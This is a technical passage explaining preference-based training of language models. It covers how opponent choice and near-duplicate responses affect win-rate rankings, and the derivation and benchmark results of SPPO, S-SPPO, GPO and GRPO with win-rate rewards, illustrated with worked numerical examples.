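For IPO, Chen and colleagues proved that no fixed distribution of opponents always ranks a Condorcet winner first. Suppose X, Y and Z are equally common, X beats each of the others 58% of the time, and Y beats Z 92% of the time. X is the Condorcet winner, but its win rate is 55% and Y's is 61%, counting a response against itself as 50%, because Y beats Z so often. Making Z rarer could put X first in this example, but under any fixed distribution that includes Z, Y would still rank above X if X's victories were narrow enough.

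This is a worst case. Win rate ranked a Condorcet winner first in about three quarters of the pools Hosseini and colleagues examined, so the failure could have affected at most the remaining quarter.

If the opponent distribution can depend on the preferences, there is always one that ranks the Condorcet winner first. The simplest one samples the winner as the opponent almost every time. The winner then has a win rate of about one half, and every other response has a lower one because it loses to the winner more often than not.

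Less extreme distributions of opponents often work too. In the earlier vote on colors, blue, the Condorcet winner, overtakes red once green makes up less than a fifth of the opponents. Training may shift the distribution this way by itself, since an improving model produces weak answers less often. Choosing such a distribution deliberately is harder, because it requires some knowledge of which response wins. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences first, for instance with dueling-bandit methods, but leave the details to future work.

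Even without a Condorcet winner, there is a smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside it, and a suitable distribution of opponents can still rank that whole group above the rest. In the running example, the group is A, B and C, and drawing opponents from the equilibrium policy ranks all three above D.

Recovering a full order is harder, even without a cycle. Chen and colleagues proved that for some transitive preferences, every distribution gives a wrong order. The following preferences, built on the same principle as their proof, have the order W, X, Y, Z:

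- W beats X 60% of the time, Y 75% and Z 55%.
- X beats Y 85% of the time and Z 65%.
- Y beats Z 60% of the time.

W's win rate is 10 points higher than X's against W and X but 10 points lower against Y and Z, so W ranks above X only if W and X make up more than half of the opponents. Y's win rate is 10 points higher than Z's against Y and Z but 20 points lower against W and X, so Y ranks above Z only if Y and Z make up more than two thirds of the opponents. No distribution of opponents can therefore rank both W above X and Y above Z.

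Strong transitivity rules out cases like this. It requires P(i,k) to be at least as large as both P(i,j) and P(j,k) whenever i ranks above j and j above k. The example above violates this condition because W beats Z only 55% of the time, while X beats Z 65% of the time. When the condition holds, a higher-ranked response does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. Its average win rate is then at least as high however the opponents are weighted, so the ranking doesn't depend on how they are sampled. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy the condition, but a judge's preferences may not, since Chawla and colleagues found violations in language models.

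The choice of opponents can change the gaps between responses even when their order stays the same. Suppose two good responses have Bradley–Terry scores of 1 and 0, and a weak one has −4. Both good responses nearly always beat the weak one, so their win rates against it differ by only 1 point. Against either good response, their win rates differ by 23 points. If 90% of the opponents are weak, IPO with β = 10 and a reference policy that gives both good responses equal probability makes the better one 1.4 times as likely as the other. If only 10% are weak, the better one becomes 8 times as likely. Chen and colleagues proved that sampling more opponents from the top of the order widens the gap between two responses whenever their win rates differ more against strong opponents, as they do here. Over repeated rounds, this can concentrate the model on a single answer.

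### Clone robustness

Voting theorists call a near-duplicate of a candidate a clone. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding clones can change the fitted reward. In its example, three groups of annotators compare three responses, and the majority preferences form a cycle. Adding one copy of the third response changes the top-ranked response from the first to the second. As in the running example, the copy shifts the average win rates, and the fitted reward changes with them.

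Procaccia and colleagues then state what a robust method should do. For any pool and any tolerance δ > 0, there must be a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has only small effects:

- The new response and its near-duplicate get rewards that differ by at most δ.
- The reward of every response already in the pool changes by at most δ.

The requirement applies to data that record the true preference probabilities. With noisy data, comparisons of a copy still provide useful information about the original.

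The standard fit fails this test even for exact copies. Exact copies are easy to merge before fitting, but near-copies remain a problem. With any similarity cutoff for merging them, a small change to a response can take it from adding nothing to counting in full.

The proposed solution gives each response a weight that changes gradually. It represents responses as points in a space where similar texts are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the pool. For example, if the space is a square with responses at three of its corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last one at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights only to 0.34 and 0.24, and the two near-copies together get 0.42. The new one gets 0.395 of this and the original 0.025, but the uneven split matters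 little if the judge treats them alike.

The method uses these weights in the fit, which then ranks responses by a weighted win rate:

weighted win rate of i = sum over all j of weight(j) × P(i,j)

If the five Cs in the running example share the weight of one response, the order returns to A, C, B, D. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the weighted fit meets their requirement if annotators value similar responses similarly.

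In another test, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris, each focused on romance, art or food, and simulated three types of annotator with different interests. In pairwise comparisons, a majority of these annotators should prefer romance to art, art to food, and food to romance. A second data set added descriptions of restaurants, a topic close to food. With the standard fit, romance had the highest reward in the original data and art had the highest in the second, as one would expect if art gains from having more opponents that it beats. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards for both data sets.

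This shows that the problem can occur with generated text, but not how often it does. The prompts required the descriptions to cover separate topics, and Procaccia and colleagues note that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might be more balanced.

Clones have a separate advantage when votes are noisy, because each copy gives the same answer another chance to win by luck. With a single hard vote per pair, one copy of C has an 18% chance of beating A, B and D. If five copies each get fresh votes, the chance that at least one beats all three is 62%. The same effect can distort public leaderboards. Simulations in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) found that submitting one clone of a model improved its best position by around eight places on average for some models and leaderboards.

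### Choosing the opponents

If a judge has compared every pair, developers can change the opponents' weights without collecting new judgments. They can therefore calculate several rankings from the same comparisons and see where the rankings differ.

**Removing near-duplicates** is the simplest option, but the similarity threshold is hard to set. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of repetition in open-ended answers, treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign that two responses had converged. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that 20% to 32% of response pairs with different ideas also exceeded 0.8 because they answered the same prompt. A filter at that threshold would therefore delete many distinct answers. An alternative is to merge responses only if they have similar content and nearly identical rows in the preference matrix, but the rows are too noisy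 for this if each entry comes from a single vote.

**Downweighting near-duplicates** avoids a sharp cutoff, but Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee of clone robustness holds only relative to a chosen representation, distance and space of possible responses. Weights based on territory also favor outliers. A garbled response far from all the others may get a large weight, even though beating it is weak evidence of quality. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) sets out general conditions for such weights, including continuity and resistance to clones, and gives a method for constructing other weights that meet them.

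*DRA-GRPO* (2025) applies a similar idea to the responses being rewarded instead of their opponents. It lowers the reward of a mathematical solution that resembles others in its group, which encourages variety but can penalize a good answer for being common. The computation required grows with the square of the group's size.

Either remedy can harm self-play. The number of duplicates in a sample from the current model reflects how often it gives each answer, so removing them changes the opponent that training is supposed to beat. Removing duplicates makes more sense for a fixed data set, or for a pool used to pick one answer for a user.

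Adding opponents from older or other models keeps one favorite answer from dominating the pool. But older models may be so weak that every good response beats them, so comparisons with them can't show which good responses are better. Other models may also add less variety than expected. *Artificial Hivemind* compared 25 models and found that the 50 most similar responses to a prompt came from about eight models on average. Mixing opponents also changes the goal, since a policy can do well against the mixture and still lose to the current model.

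**Keeping the opponents fixed within a round** makes win rates comparable. In the running example, B wins 65% of its comparisons against C and D, while A wins 57.5% against B and C. B looks better only because its opponents were easier to beat. But a fixed set becomes outdated as the model improves, and the model may learn to exploit those opponents' weaknesses. With a single baseline model, the ranking shows only which responses beat that baseline. Drawing new opponents for every update avoids these problems but makes the rewards noisier. The pool can affect more than the ranking. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that when rewards depend on the group, GRPO also trains each response to lower the rewards of the others.

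**Leaving one response out** tests whether a ranking depends on a single opponent. In the original pool of four, the win-rate order is A, C, B, D, and the test gives the following results:

| Response left out | Order of the rest | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | B overtakes C |
| B | A and C tied, then D | A loses its lead |
| C | A, B, D | None |
| D | A, C, B | None |

A's lead over C therefore depends on B, and C's lead over B depends on A. A cautious option is to give both responses in such a pair equal rewards. But small pools with close preferences will often contain such pairs, and the dependence doesn't show which order is right.

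The test can also miss large groups of clones. Leaving out one of five Cs turns B's lead into a tie with A, but leaving out one of twenty changes almost nothing, so it is better to leave out the whole group as well. A change in the order may be justified when the removed response is distinct, because real information is lost, but removing a near-duplicate should change little. In tests on figure-skating and deliberation data, *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) found that voting rules were much more likely to pass this kind of deletion test when the two candidates were close to being clones.

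## Training in rounds on estimated win rates

Once a model has trained on a ranking, it produces different responses, so win rates measured against its earlier responses are out of date. Methods that aim at the equilibrium policy therefore work in rounds. In each round, the current model writes new responses, a judge compares them, and the model trains on each response's win rate against the model's current output.

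### Why one fixed ranking is not enough

In the running example, the policy starts by giving A, B, C and D equal probability. Each round multiplies every response's probability by exp(2w), where w is its win rate, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If w always comes from the original comparisons, A gains the most in every round. It has 75% of the probability after 10 rounds and 99.9% after 50. With more rounds, the policy approaches always giving A, even though C beats A 55% of the time.

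Recomputing the win rates after each round prevents this. As A becomes more common, more of each response's opponents are copies of A, so C's win rate moves toward 0.55 and C starts to gain on A. A rise in C then helps B, which beats C 60% of the time, and a rise in B helps A. The only mixture of all three in which none of them gains is the equilibrium policy, with 2/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 4/7 for C, although training may circle around this mixture instead of converging to it. A policy that always gives A also doesn't change, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero, but if C had any probability at all, however small, that probability would grow.

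### From multiplicative weights to a squared loss

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) turned this procedure into a training method for language models, called SPPO. The derivation has four steps. Let π_t be the policy in round t, and let w_t(i) be response i's win rate against π_t, where a response matched against itself counts as half a win.

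**1. The ideal update.** SPPO starts from multiplicative weights, a method for solving two-player games that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire analyzed in 1999:

π_{t+1}(i) = π_t(i) × exp(η × w_t(i)) / Z_t

The step size η controls how far one round moves the policy. The normalizer Z_t = Σ_j π_t(j) × exp(η × w_t(j)) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The updated policy is the IPO solution from the previous section with the current policy as both the reference and the opponent.

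**2. The logarithm.** A language model has no list of probabilities to multiply. Taking logarithms gives a condition that training can check one response at a time:

log(π_{t+1}(i) / π_t(i)) = η × w_t(i) − log Z_t

The left side is the log-ratio, the change in the response's log-probability since the start of the round. Computing it requires running the model being trained once and a frozen copy once.

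**3. A constant for the normalizer.** Calculating Z_t exactly would require every possible response, and estimating it takes extra samples and judgments, so SPPO replaces log Z_t with η/2. If every comparison were a coin flip, all win rates in a large pool would be close to one half and η/2 would be right. If the responses had a strict order in which the better one always won, log Z_t would be log((e^η − 1)/η). This is 0.54 when η is 1, and its ratio to η approaches 1 as η grows. The average win rate under π_t is exactly one half, because a policy ties with itself, so log Z_t is never below η/2.

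**4. The loss.** Training minimizes the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over the sampled responses:

[ log(π(i) / π_t(i)) − η × (w(i) − ½) ]²

Here w(i) is the win rate within a pool of K responses, which estimates the win rate against the whole policy. A response that wins half the time has a target of zero, so its probability should stay the same. At the start of a round, when the log-ratio is zero, this loss has the same gradient as ordinary reinforcement learning with w(i) − ½ as the advantage. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, SPPO collects all its samples before the round begins.

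### What the convergence theorem covers

Wu and colleagues proved that the ideal update approaches the equilibrium in a limited sense, and a short calculation shows how. Adding up the equation in step 2 over T rounds gives

log(π_{T+1}(i) / π_1(i)) = ηT × P(i beats π̄) − (log Z_1 + … + log Z_T)

where π̄ is the average of the T policies. No probability can exceed 1, so the left side is at most log(1/π_1(i)). Each log Z_t is at most η/2 + η²/8, by another of Hoeffding's results. Rearranging gives

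P(i beats π̄) ≤ ½ + η/8 + log(1/π_1(i)) / (ηT)

With a small step size and many rounds, no response beats the average policy much more than half the time. In the running example, with equal starting probabilities, η = 1/3 and 100 rounds, the upper bound on any response's win rate against the average policy is 58.3%.

For a language model the bound is far looser, because any particular long response starts with an extremely low probability. If that probability is e^−100, it takes 20,000 rounds with the best choice of η to guarantee that the response beats the average policy no more than 55% of the time. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds with η = 1,000, and they tested the latest policy instead of the average. We can use the theorem to understand where the update comes from, but not to predict how well the trained models will do.

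### One step on the running example

Starting from the uniform policy with η = 2, the true log Z is 1.034, and the constant SPPO uses in its place is 1.0. The table gives the exact update, SPPO's target for each log-ratio, and the policy that best fits those targets.

| | Win rate | Exact new probability | SPPO's target | Best fit to the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.6375 | 0.318 | +0.275 | 0.316 |
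| **B** | 0.525 | 0.254 | +0.050 | 0.254 |
| **C** | 0.5625 | 0.274 | +0.125 | 0.273 |
| **D** | 0.275 | 0.154 | −0.450 | 0.156 |

No policy can meet all four targets, because the probabilities would add up to 1.035. The best fit spreads the error over the four responses and is within 0.002 of the exact update. Against the exact new policy, A's win rate is 0.599, C's is 0.537, B's is 0.495 and D's is 0.240. B's target was positive in the first round and is slightly negative in the second. The judge's preferences are the same, but D, which B beats easily, has become rarer.

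With η = 1,000, A's target becomes +137.5, but its log-probability can rise by at most 1.39 before A has all the probability. The exact update would therefore move nearly all the probability to A in one round. In the experiments, the training schedule presumably prevented such a large change, since it used a low learning rate and a single pass over each round's prompts. The targets then mainly set the direction and relative strength of each push, and readers can infer little about the actual step size from the stated η.

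### What to keep from the ranking

Judging a pool produces a win rate for every response, but many methods train on less than that. There are three common choices:

- Keep every response with its win rate.
- Keep only the best and the worst response.
- Keep only the order, and treat neighboring ranks as equally far apart.

The table shows the result of each choice on the running example, starting from the uniform policy with η = 2. For best and worst, A and D meet their SPPO targets exactly, and B and C split the remaining probability equally. For the order, we give each response the win rate it would have if it always beat everything ranked below it (0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125), then apply the exact update to these win rates.

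| What training keeps | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All win rates | 0.318 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.154 |
| Best and worst | 0.329 | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.159 |
| Order only | 0.455 | 0.167 | 0.276 | 0.102 |

Keeping only the best and worst responses removes the cycle from the training data. The data still shows that A beats D, but no longer shows that C beats A or that B beats C. Later rounds can still correct this once A is common enough for C to come first in some pools.

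Selecting only the responses with the highest and lowest win rates also selects for judging errors. Suppose five responses are equally good and every comparison is a coin flip. On average, the response with the most wins has a win rate of 0.76, counting the comparison with itself as half a win, and the one with the fewest has 0.24. Training on all five would include the same noise, but also the responses with win rates near 0.5, whose targets are close to zero. Using the judge's probabilities instead of binary wins reduces the problem if the judge gives similar responses a probability near 0.5.

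Keeping only the order discards the margins. In the running example, it treats the 0.04 gap between C and B like the 0.25 gap between B and D. This matters more in later rounds because, near the equilibrium, the win rates of A, B and C all approach one half and their SPPO targets shrink toward zero. Targets based on rank stay just as far apart, so the model keeps making full-sized changes in response to differences that have almost vanished. On the other hand, a judge that gets the winners right but is overconfident about the margins can't distort the order.

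### Contrastive losses on best–worst pairs

The main alternative to SPPO's regression is a contrastive loss, which depends only on the difference between two responses. Let a be the winner's log-ratio divided by η, and b the loser's. If the winner's label is certain, the losses are

- DPO: −log(1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))))
- IPO: (a − b − 1)²
- SPPO: (a − ½)² + (b + ½)²

DPO and IPO each give the same loss for a = ½ and b = −½ as for a = −2 and b = −3, because a − b is 1 in both cases. In the second case, though, the winner has become less probable, and the lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair. SPPO's loss is 0 in the first case and 12.5 in the second. Wu and colleagues consider this SPPO's main practical advantage when there is only one pair per prompt, and they cite earlier findings that DPO can lower the loser's probability while barely changing the winner's.

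The advantage disappears when the comparison includes every response. The differences between all the log-ratios then determine the whole policy, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. A squared loss on differences in win rate also avoids the approximation in step 3, since log Z_t cancels. REBEL, a method from 2024, uses this kind of loss.

Iterative DPO repeats DPO in rounds, with new responses each time and the latest model as the reference policy. Although DPO assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, its implicit reward orders responses by their win rate against the distribution that supplied the comparisons. If every round draws independent pairs from the current policy and labels them with the judge's probabilities, that distribution is the current policy. The implicit reward is then the same for all the responses in use only when each wins half its comparisons, as at the equilibrium.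 So the new comparisons, more than the loss, direct training toward the equilibrium. Best–worst selection breaks this argument because the pairs are no longer independent draws, and Wu and colleagues note that iterative DPO has no proof of convergence to the equilibrium.

Direct Nash Optimization (Corby Rosset and colleagues, 2024) shows how similar the two approaches can be. According to Wu and colleagues, its derivation also starts from the exponential update, but the method fits the gaps between win rates with a cross-entropy loss and has a bound on the error from finite samples. In their experiments, Rosset and colleagues instead used the ordinary DPO loss on pairs of responses. They formed the pairs from GPT-4's scores and added GPT-4's own answers to the training data. The results are therefore evidence about iterative DPO with a strong judge and a strong teacher, and can't show whether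 the derived loss works.

### SPPO's results

Wu and colleagues took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and discarded the responses that came with them. They used a third of the prompts in each of three rounds. The model generated five responses per prompt, and PairRM, a small judge model, compared them. They then used SPPO to train the model on the best and worst responses, estimating the win rate of each against all five. Selecting the best and worst differs from the derivation, which averages over ordinary samples, but it matched the setup of an existing iterative-DPO model.

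The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. GPT-4 Turbo favors long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result for answers of equal length. Three rounds of training raised this rate from 22.9% to 38.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 17.1% to 28.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are useful for comparing methods but not for judging what current models can do.

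On Mistral, Wu and colleagues also ran iterative DPO and iterative IPO with the same judge and prompts. Their iterative DPO baseline looks weak next to a later one in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024), which used best–worst pairs and the same starting model, judge and prompt collection. Yuan and Gu had also worked on SPPO.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Plain win rate after round 3 | Average length (characters) |
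|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, baseline for SPPO | 23.8%, 21.1%, 20.1% | 22.5% | 2,760 |
| DPO, baseline for SPPO | 23.8%, 24.2%, 22.3% | 23.4% | 2,189 |
| SPPO | 24.8%, 26.9%, 28.5% | 31.0% | 2,163 |
| DPO, later run | 25.4%, 26.9%, 30.0% | 37.6% | 2,736 |

After three rounds, the two DPO runs differ by 7.7 points, while SPPO and the later DPO run differ by 1.4. Careful tuning evidently matters more than the choice between these losses. He et al. did not rerun SPPO, and they made up to four passes over the prompts per round, compared with one for SPPO, so their result doesn't show that DPO is better either.

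SPPO does seem to harm performance on other benchmarks less. The original Mistral model solved 41.9% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After three rounds of training, it solved 42.7% with SPPO, 37.5% with IPO and 32.3% with the DPO baseline. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, SPPO's score fell from 7.51 to 7.21, then recovered to 7.59. The later DPO run's score fell from 7.64 to 7.43 over three rounds.

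Training against a small judge can also introduce flaws that don't show up in that judge's rankings. PairRM ranked the final IPO model above the final SPPO model, even though the IPO model did worst of the four on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's preference for long answers, which IPO training had exploited.

One ablation tested how much the estimated win rates contribute. Wu and colleagues still picked the best and worst of five responses, but estimated the win rates used as training targets from only those two. The final length-controlled win rate was 28.3%, compared with 28.5% when the estimates used all five, and the plain win rate was 28.2%, compared with 31.0%. More accurate targets therefore made little difference to the length-controlled win rate when the two responses were chosen from all five. No experiment trained on all five responses, so it is unclear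 whether including the middle three would have helped.

Accelerated Preference Optimization, the method He and colleagues propose, pushes the model further in the direction of its latest change after each round. With a push of 30%, iterative DPO reached a win rate of 31.7% after three rounds instead of 30.0%. By their formula, each round's reward eventually counts 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43, times as much, so some of the gain may come from taking larger steps. In their ablation, pushes of 20%, 30% and 40% after the first round gave win rates of 25.3%, 28.2% and 24.4%, with no other change. The scatter in these results is a guide to noise, so differences of one or two points between single training runs on this benchmark are weak evidence.

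### Correcting the targets for similar responses

A judge can be very confident about two responses that mean the same thing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found that PairRM often gave extreme win rates to pairs with a similarity above 0.9, so SPPO trained hard on differences that hardly existed. Their method, published in June 2026, makes two changes. The first shrinks the target:

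corrected win rate = ½ + (1 − S) × (win rate − ½)

S is the similarity between the best and worst response, as measured by a separate small model that represents texts as vectors. S is 1 when the two meanings are identical, and the method sets negative values to 0. If S is 0.8, a win rate of 0.90 becomes 0.58. The other change adds a penalty when the model being trained has similar internal representations of the two responses, so that it doesn't lose the ability to tell responses apart.

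Chen and colleagues tested each change separately on Llama-3-8B. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 35.7% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| Corrected targets only | 38.4% | 43.9% | 46.2% |
| Representation penalty only | 37.0% | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| Both (S-SPPO) | 38.2% | 44.8% | 47.5% |

Corrected targets alone give a final gain of 1.4 points, the penalty alone gives 0.4, and the two together give 2.7. The judge, the prompts and the number of responses were the same throughout, so the gain comes either from the changes to the loss and its targets or from chance. Two other similarity models gave 46.9% and 47.7%, which makes chance less likely. The changes took about five extra seconds in a 66-minute round, 49 minutes of which went to writing and judging the responses.

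These figures are not comparable with SPPO's original 38.8%, because they come from a newer version of the benchmark's judge. With the original version, S-SPPO scored 41.0%, 2.2 points higher than SPPO. On Arena-Hard, SPPO fell from 31.0 to 29.8 over the three rounds and S-SPPO rose from 30.0 to 31.5. SPPO's drop of 1.2 points on 500 prompts is within sampling error, though Chen and colleagues call it a severe collapse.

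The correction can also change which policy is the equilibrium. Suppose A and B in the running example have a similarity of 0.8 and all other pairs have 0. A's 70% win rate over B becomes 54%, and the equilibrium moves from 29% A, 14% B and 57% C to 53% A, 26% B and 21% C. If all pairs were equally similar, the correction would only slow training down. Chen and colleagues proved that an equilibrium still exists if the correction applies to each pair separately, because the two players' win rates still add up to 1. In training, the correction applies to a response's average win rate instead, which the proof doesn't cover.

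This can do harm because a preference between similar responses is not always spurious. For example, two explanations of inflation can be almost identical except that one gets the direction of prices wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that their correction never reverses a preference and at worst weakens the signal. They limit their claims to general conversation, excluding advanced mathematics and code.

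### General Preference Optimization: the judge or the loss

Zhang and colleagues, who built the General Preference Model, also proposed a loss to go with it, General Preference Optimization (GPO). It has the same form as SPPO's but replaces the win rate with the average log-odds of winning and sets the normalizer term to zero. Log-odds, unlike win rates, have no upper limit. Going from a 90% to a 99% chance of winning adds 0.09 to the win rate but more than doubles the log-odds, from 2.2 to 4.6. GPO therefore gives much more weight to lopsided comparisons, including those where the judge is wrongly confident.

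It also aims at a different equilibrium. In the running example the difference is small, because no comparison within the cycle is very lopsided. But if A beat B 99% of the time, the log-odds equilibrium would give C 88% of the probability, while the win-rate equilibrium would give it 77%. B would beat the log-odds policy 55% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both losses and two types of judge, each in two sizes. Their experiment separates the effect of the judge from the effect of the loss better than the other experiments do. The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 results after three rounds, with the length-controlled win rate first and the plain win rate second.

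| Judge | SPPO loss | GPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 2 billion parameters | 40.0% / 42.1% | 42.2% / 44.2% |
| General Preference Model, 2 billion | 36.1% / 45.6% | 37.7% / 48.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, 8 billion | 42.6% / 40.9% | 40.4% / 38.6% |
| General Preference Model, 8 billion | 39.5% / 41.6% | 39.0% / 41.5% |

Replacing the Bradley–Terry judge with the General Preference Model raised the plain win rate by 0.7 to 4.1 points in all four comparisons, but lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1.4 to 4.5 points. It also made the answers 17% to 65% longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their judge favors thorough answers that cover several aspects of a prompt. That is possible, but the simpler explanation is that it rewards length. When they divided each log-ratio by the length of the response, models trained with the two judges scored almost the same after one round, 45.6%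 and 45.5% with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator. Without the division, they scored 55.7% and 53.2%.

The effect of the loss depends on the round. GPO led SPPO by 2.0 to 4.4 length-controlled points after each of the first two rounds, with every judge. In the third round it kept its lead with the smaller judges but lost it with the larger ones, where its scores fell while SPPO's kept rising. The third-round results therefore don't support Zhang and colleagues' description of GPO as consistently better. GPO may change the model more in each round, as a larger step size would, but they did not test this by varying the step size.

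The highest length-controlled score in the table, 42.6%, came from the SPPO loss with a Bradley–Terry judge. Such a judge can't represent cyclic preferences, so SPPO's gains on this benchmark don't depend on its ability to handle them.

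## Using win rates as rewards in online reinforcement learning

SPPO judged responses to about 20,000 prompts before the model wrote new responses. Online reinforcement learning shortens this cycle to a single update, which may cover only a hundred or so prompts. Each win rate is therefore almost always measured against responses from the current model.

### From rewards to advantages

The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the current model writes a pool of K responses, and each response gets a reward r(i). GRPO compares that reward with the rest of the pool:

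advantage(i) = (r(i) − mean of the pool's rewards) / standard deviation of the pool's rewards

The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the advantage. To keep the step small, clipping removes any further gain from changing a probability once it has moved by a set fraction, such as 20%, and a penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference policy. GRPO compares each reward with the pool's mean, whereas PPO, an older method, trains a second network to predict the expected reward.

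We can train on comparisons by using each response's win rate in the pool as its reward. The mean win rate in a pool is always one half, so the advantage before scaling is the win rate minus one half. In the running example, that is +0.183 for A, +0.033 for B, +0.083 for C and −0.300 for D. SPPO's targets are proportional to this unscaled advantage. ArenaRL, Tournament-GRPO and Topological Consensus Rewards also train online, but they use ranks, tournament points or a pruned set of comparisons instead of plain win rates.

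### A reward whose average never changes

Training is usually meant to raise the average reward of the model's responses, but when the reward is a response's win rate against others from the same policy, that average is one half for every policy. The mean reward therefore stays flat throughout training, so developers have to measure progress against fixed opponents.

Training can still improve the model, and Gao and colleagues give a formula that explains why. It covers any reward that depends on the rest of the pool. They separate a response's own reward from its effect on the total reward of the others, and prove that GRPO's expected update favors responses according to

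own reward − (1/(K−1)) × effect on the others' rewards

The minus sign comes from GRPO subtracting the pool's mean, which includes the others' rewards. With win rates, the others lose exactly what a response gains, so the expression becomes K/(K−1) times the response's own win rate, plus a constant that has no effect. The update still favors responses that beat the current model. An update designed to raise the pool's total reward would weight the response's gain and the others' loss equally, so they would cancel.

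Gao and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum game in which each response's payoff is its reward minus the average reward of the others. Subtracting this average is a flaw when the reward is meant to improve the whole pool, because training then penalizes a response for helping the others. It does no harm when win rates are the only reward, because the aim is already to beat the others. The expected update is zero only when every response in use wins half its comparisons against the current policy, as at the equilibrium.

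However, the update need not be the gradient of any objective. In the running example, training can move probability around the cycle, from A to C to B and back to A. No objective can rise with each of these shifts, because it would have to end higher than it started for the same policy. An objective exists only if the margins add up, so that A's margin over C equals A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. Those two margins are 0.20 and 0.10, so A would have to beat C with probability 0.80, but the actual probability is 0.45. Bradley–Terry preferences would give 0.78, which also misses the condition slightly, but training on them still leads to the best response.

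The paper's training runs tested rewards for diversity and for matching a target distribution of answers, but not win rates. In 12 runs, a 9-billion-parameter model chose among four options, and its final probabilities differed from the predicted ones by at most 0.018 in total. These results support the general formula, but the conclusions about win rates depend on the proof.

### Combining win rates with other rewards

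Developers often add a second reward, such as one for correct formatting. GRPO then gives the win rate K/(K−1) times the weight they intended, relative to the second reward. The mean reward over the pool of K responses includes the response's own reward, so subtracting that mean cancels, on average, 1/K of an ordinary reward. The mean win rate is always one half, so subtracting it does not cancel any part of the win-rate reward.

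A bonus for differing from the other responses has the opposite problem. A response that is far from the others raises their bonuses as well as its own, which raises the mean. The table shows how much weight GRPO gives each reward compared with an ordinary reward, assuming the developer intended equal weights and wanted each response to earn only its own reward.

| Pool size | Win rate | Bonus for differing from the others |
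|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

With pools of two, GRPO doubles the win rate, and the diversity bonus has no effect. Gao and colleagues saw the bonus fail in training. When they rewarded quality and diversity together in pools of two, the number of distinct answers in ten samples fell from 4.33 before training to 2.65 after it.

The proposed solution, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the whole pool, and it raised the number to 4.56. But if the reward is a win rate, Team-GRPO gives every response in a pool of three or more an advantage of exactly zero, because the pool's win rates always add up to the same total. Multiplying the win-rate coefficient by (K−1)/K is a simpler correction. These weights apply when GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

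### Dividing by the standard deviation

The win rates in the running example have a standard deviation of 0.181. The table shows the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, first for the original pool and then for a pool where every margin is a tenth as large, so A beats B 52% of the time instead of 70%.

| | Win rate | Advantage | Win rate, margins a tenth as large | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
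| **A** | 0.683 | 1.01 | 0.518 | 1.01 |
| **B** | 0.533 | 0.18 | 0.503 | 0.18 |
| **C** | 0.583 | 0.46 | 0.508 | 0.46 |
| **D** | 0.200 | −1.65 | 0.470 | −1.65 |

The advantages are identical, so the model learns as much from four nearly equal responses as from four clearly different ones. This is harmful when the judge makes errors. If each win rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, these errors account for about 7% of the variance in win rates among the clearly different responses and 88% among the nearly equal ones.

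Not dividing rewards by their standard deviation avoids exaggerating small differences between responses only if the judge gives probabilities rather than win-or-lose votes. With votes, a judge that ranks eight responses consistently gives them win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however small the differences between them. Even if the judge decides each pair by coin flip, the standard deviation of the win rates is typically about 58% of what it is under a consistent ranking.

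The division can also change the policy that training aims for. In a pool of two, the win rates are P and 1 − P, and dividing by their standard deviation gives +1 and −1 for any P other than one half. A 55% preference then counts as much as a 90% one, so training uses only the majority verdicts. For the running example, we can calculate the mixture of A, B and C at which the expected update is zero:

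| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division (the equilibrium policy) | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Division, pools of three | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Division, pools of two | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Gao and colleagues found a similar shift with a diversity bonus, where the division changed the probability of the best answer by up to 0.19.

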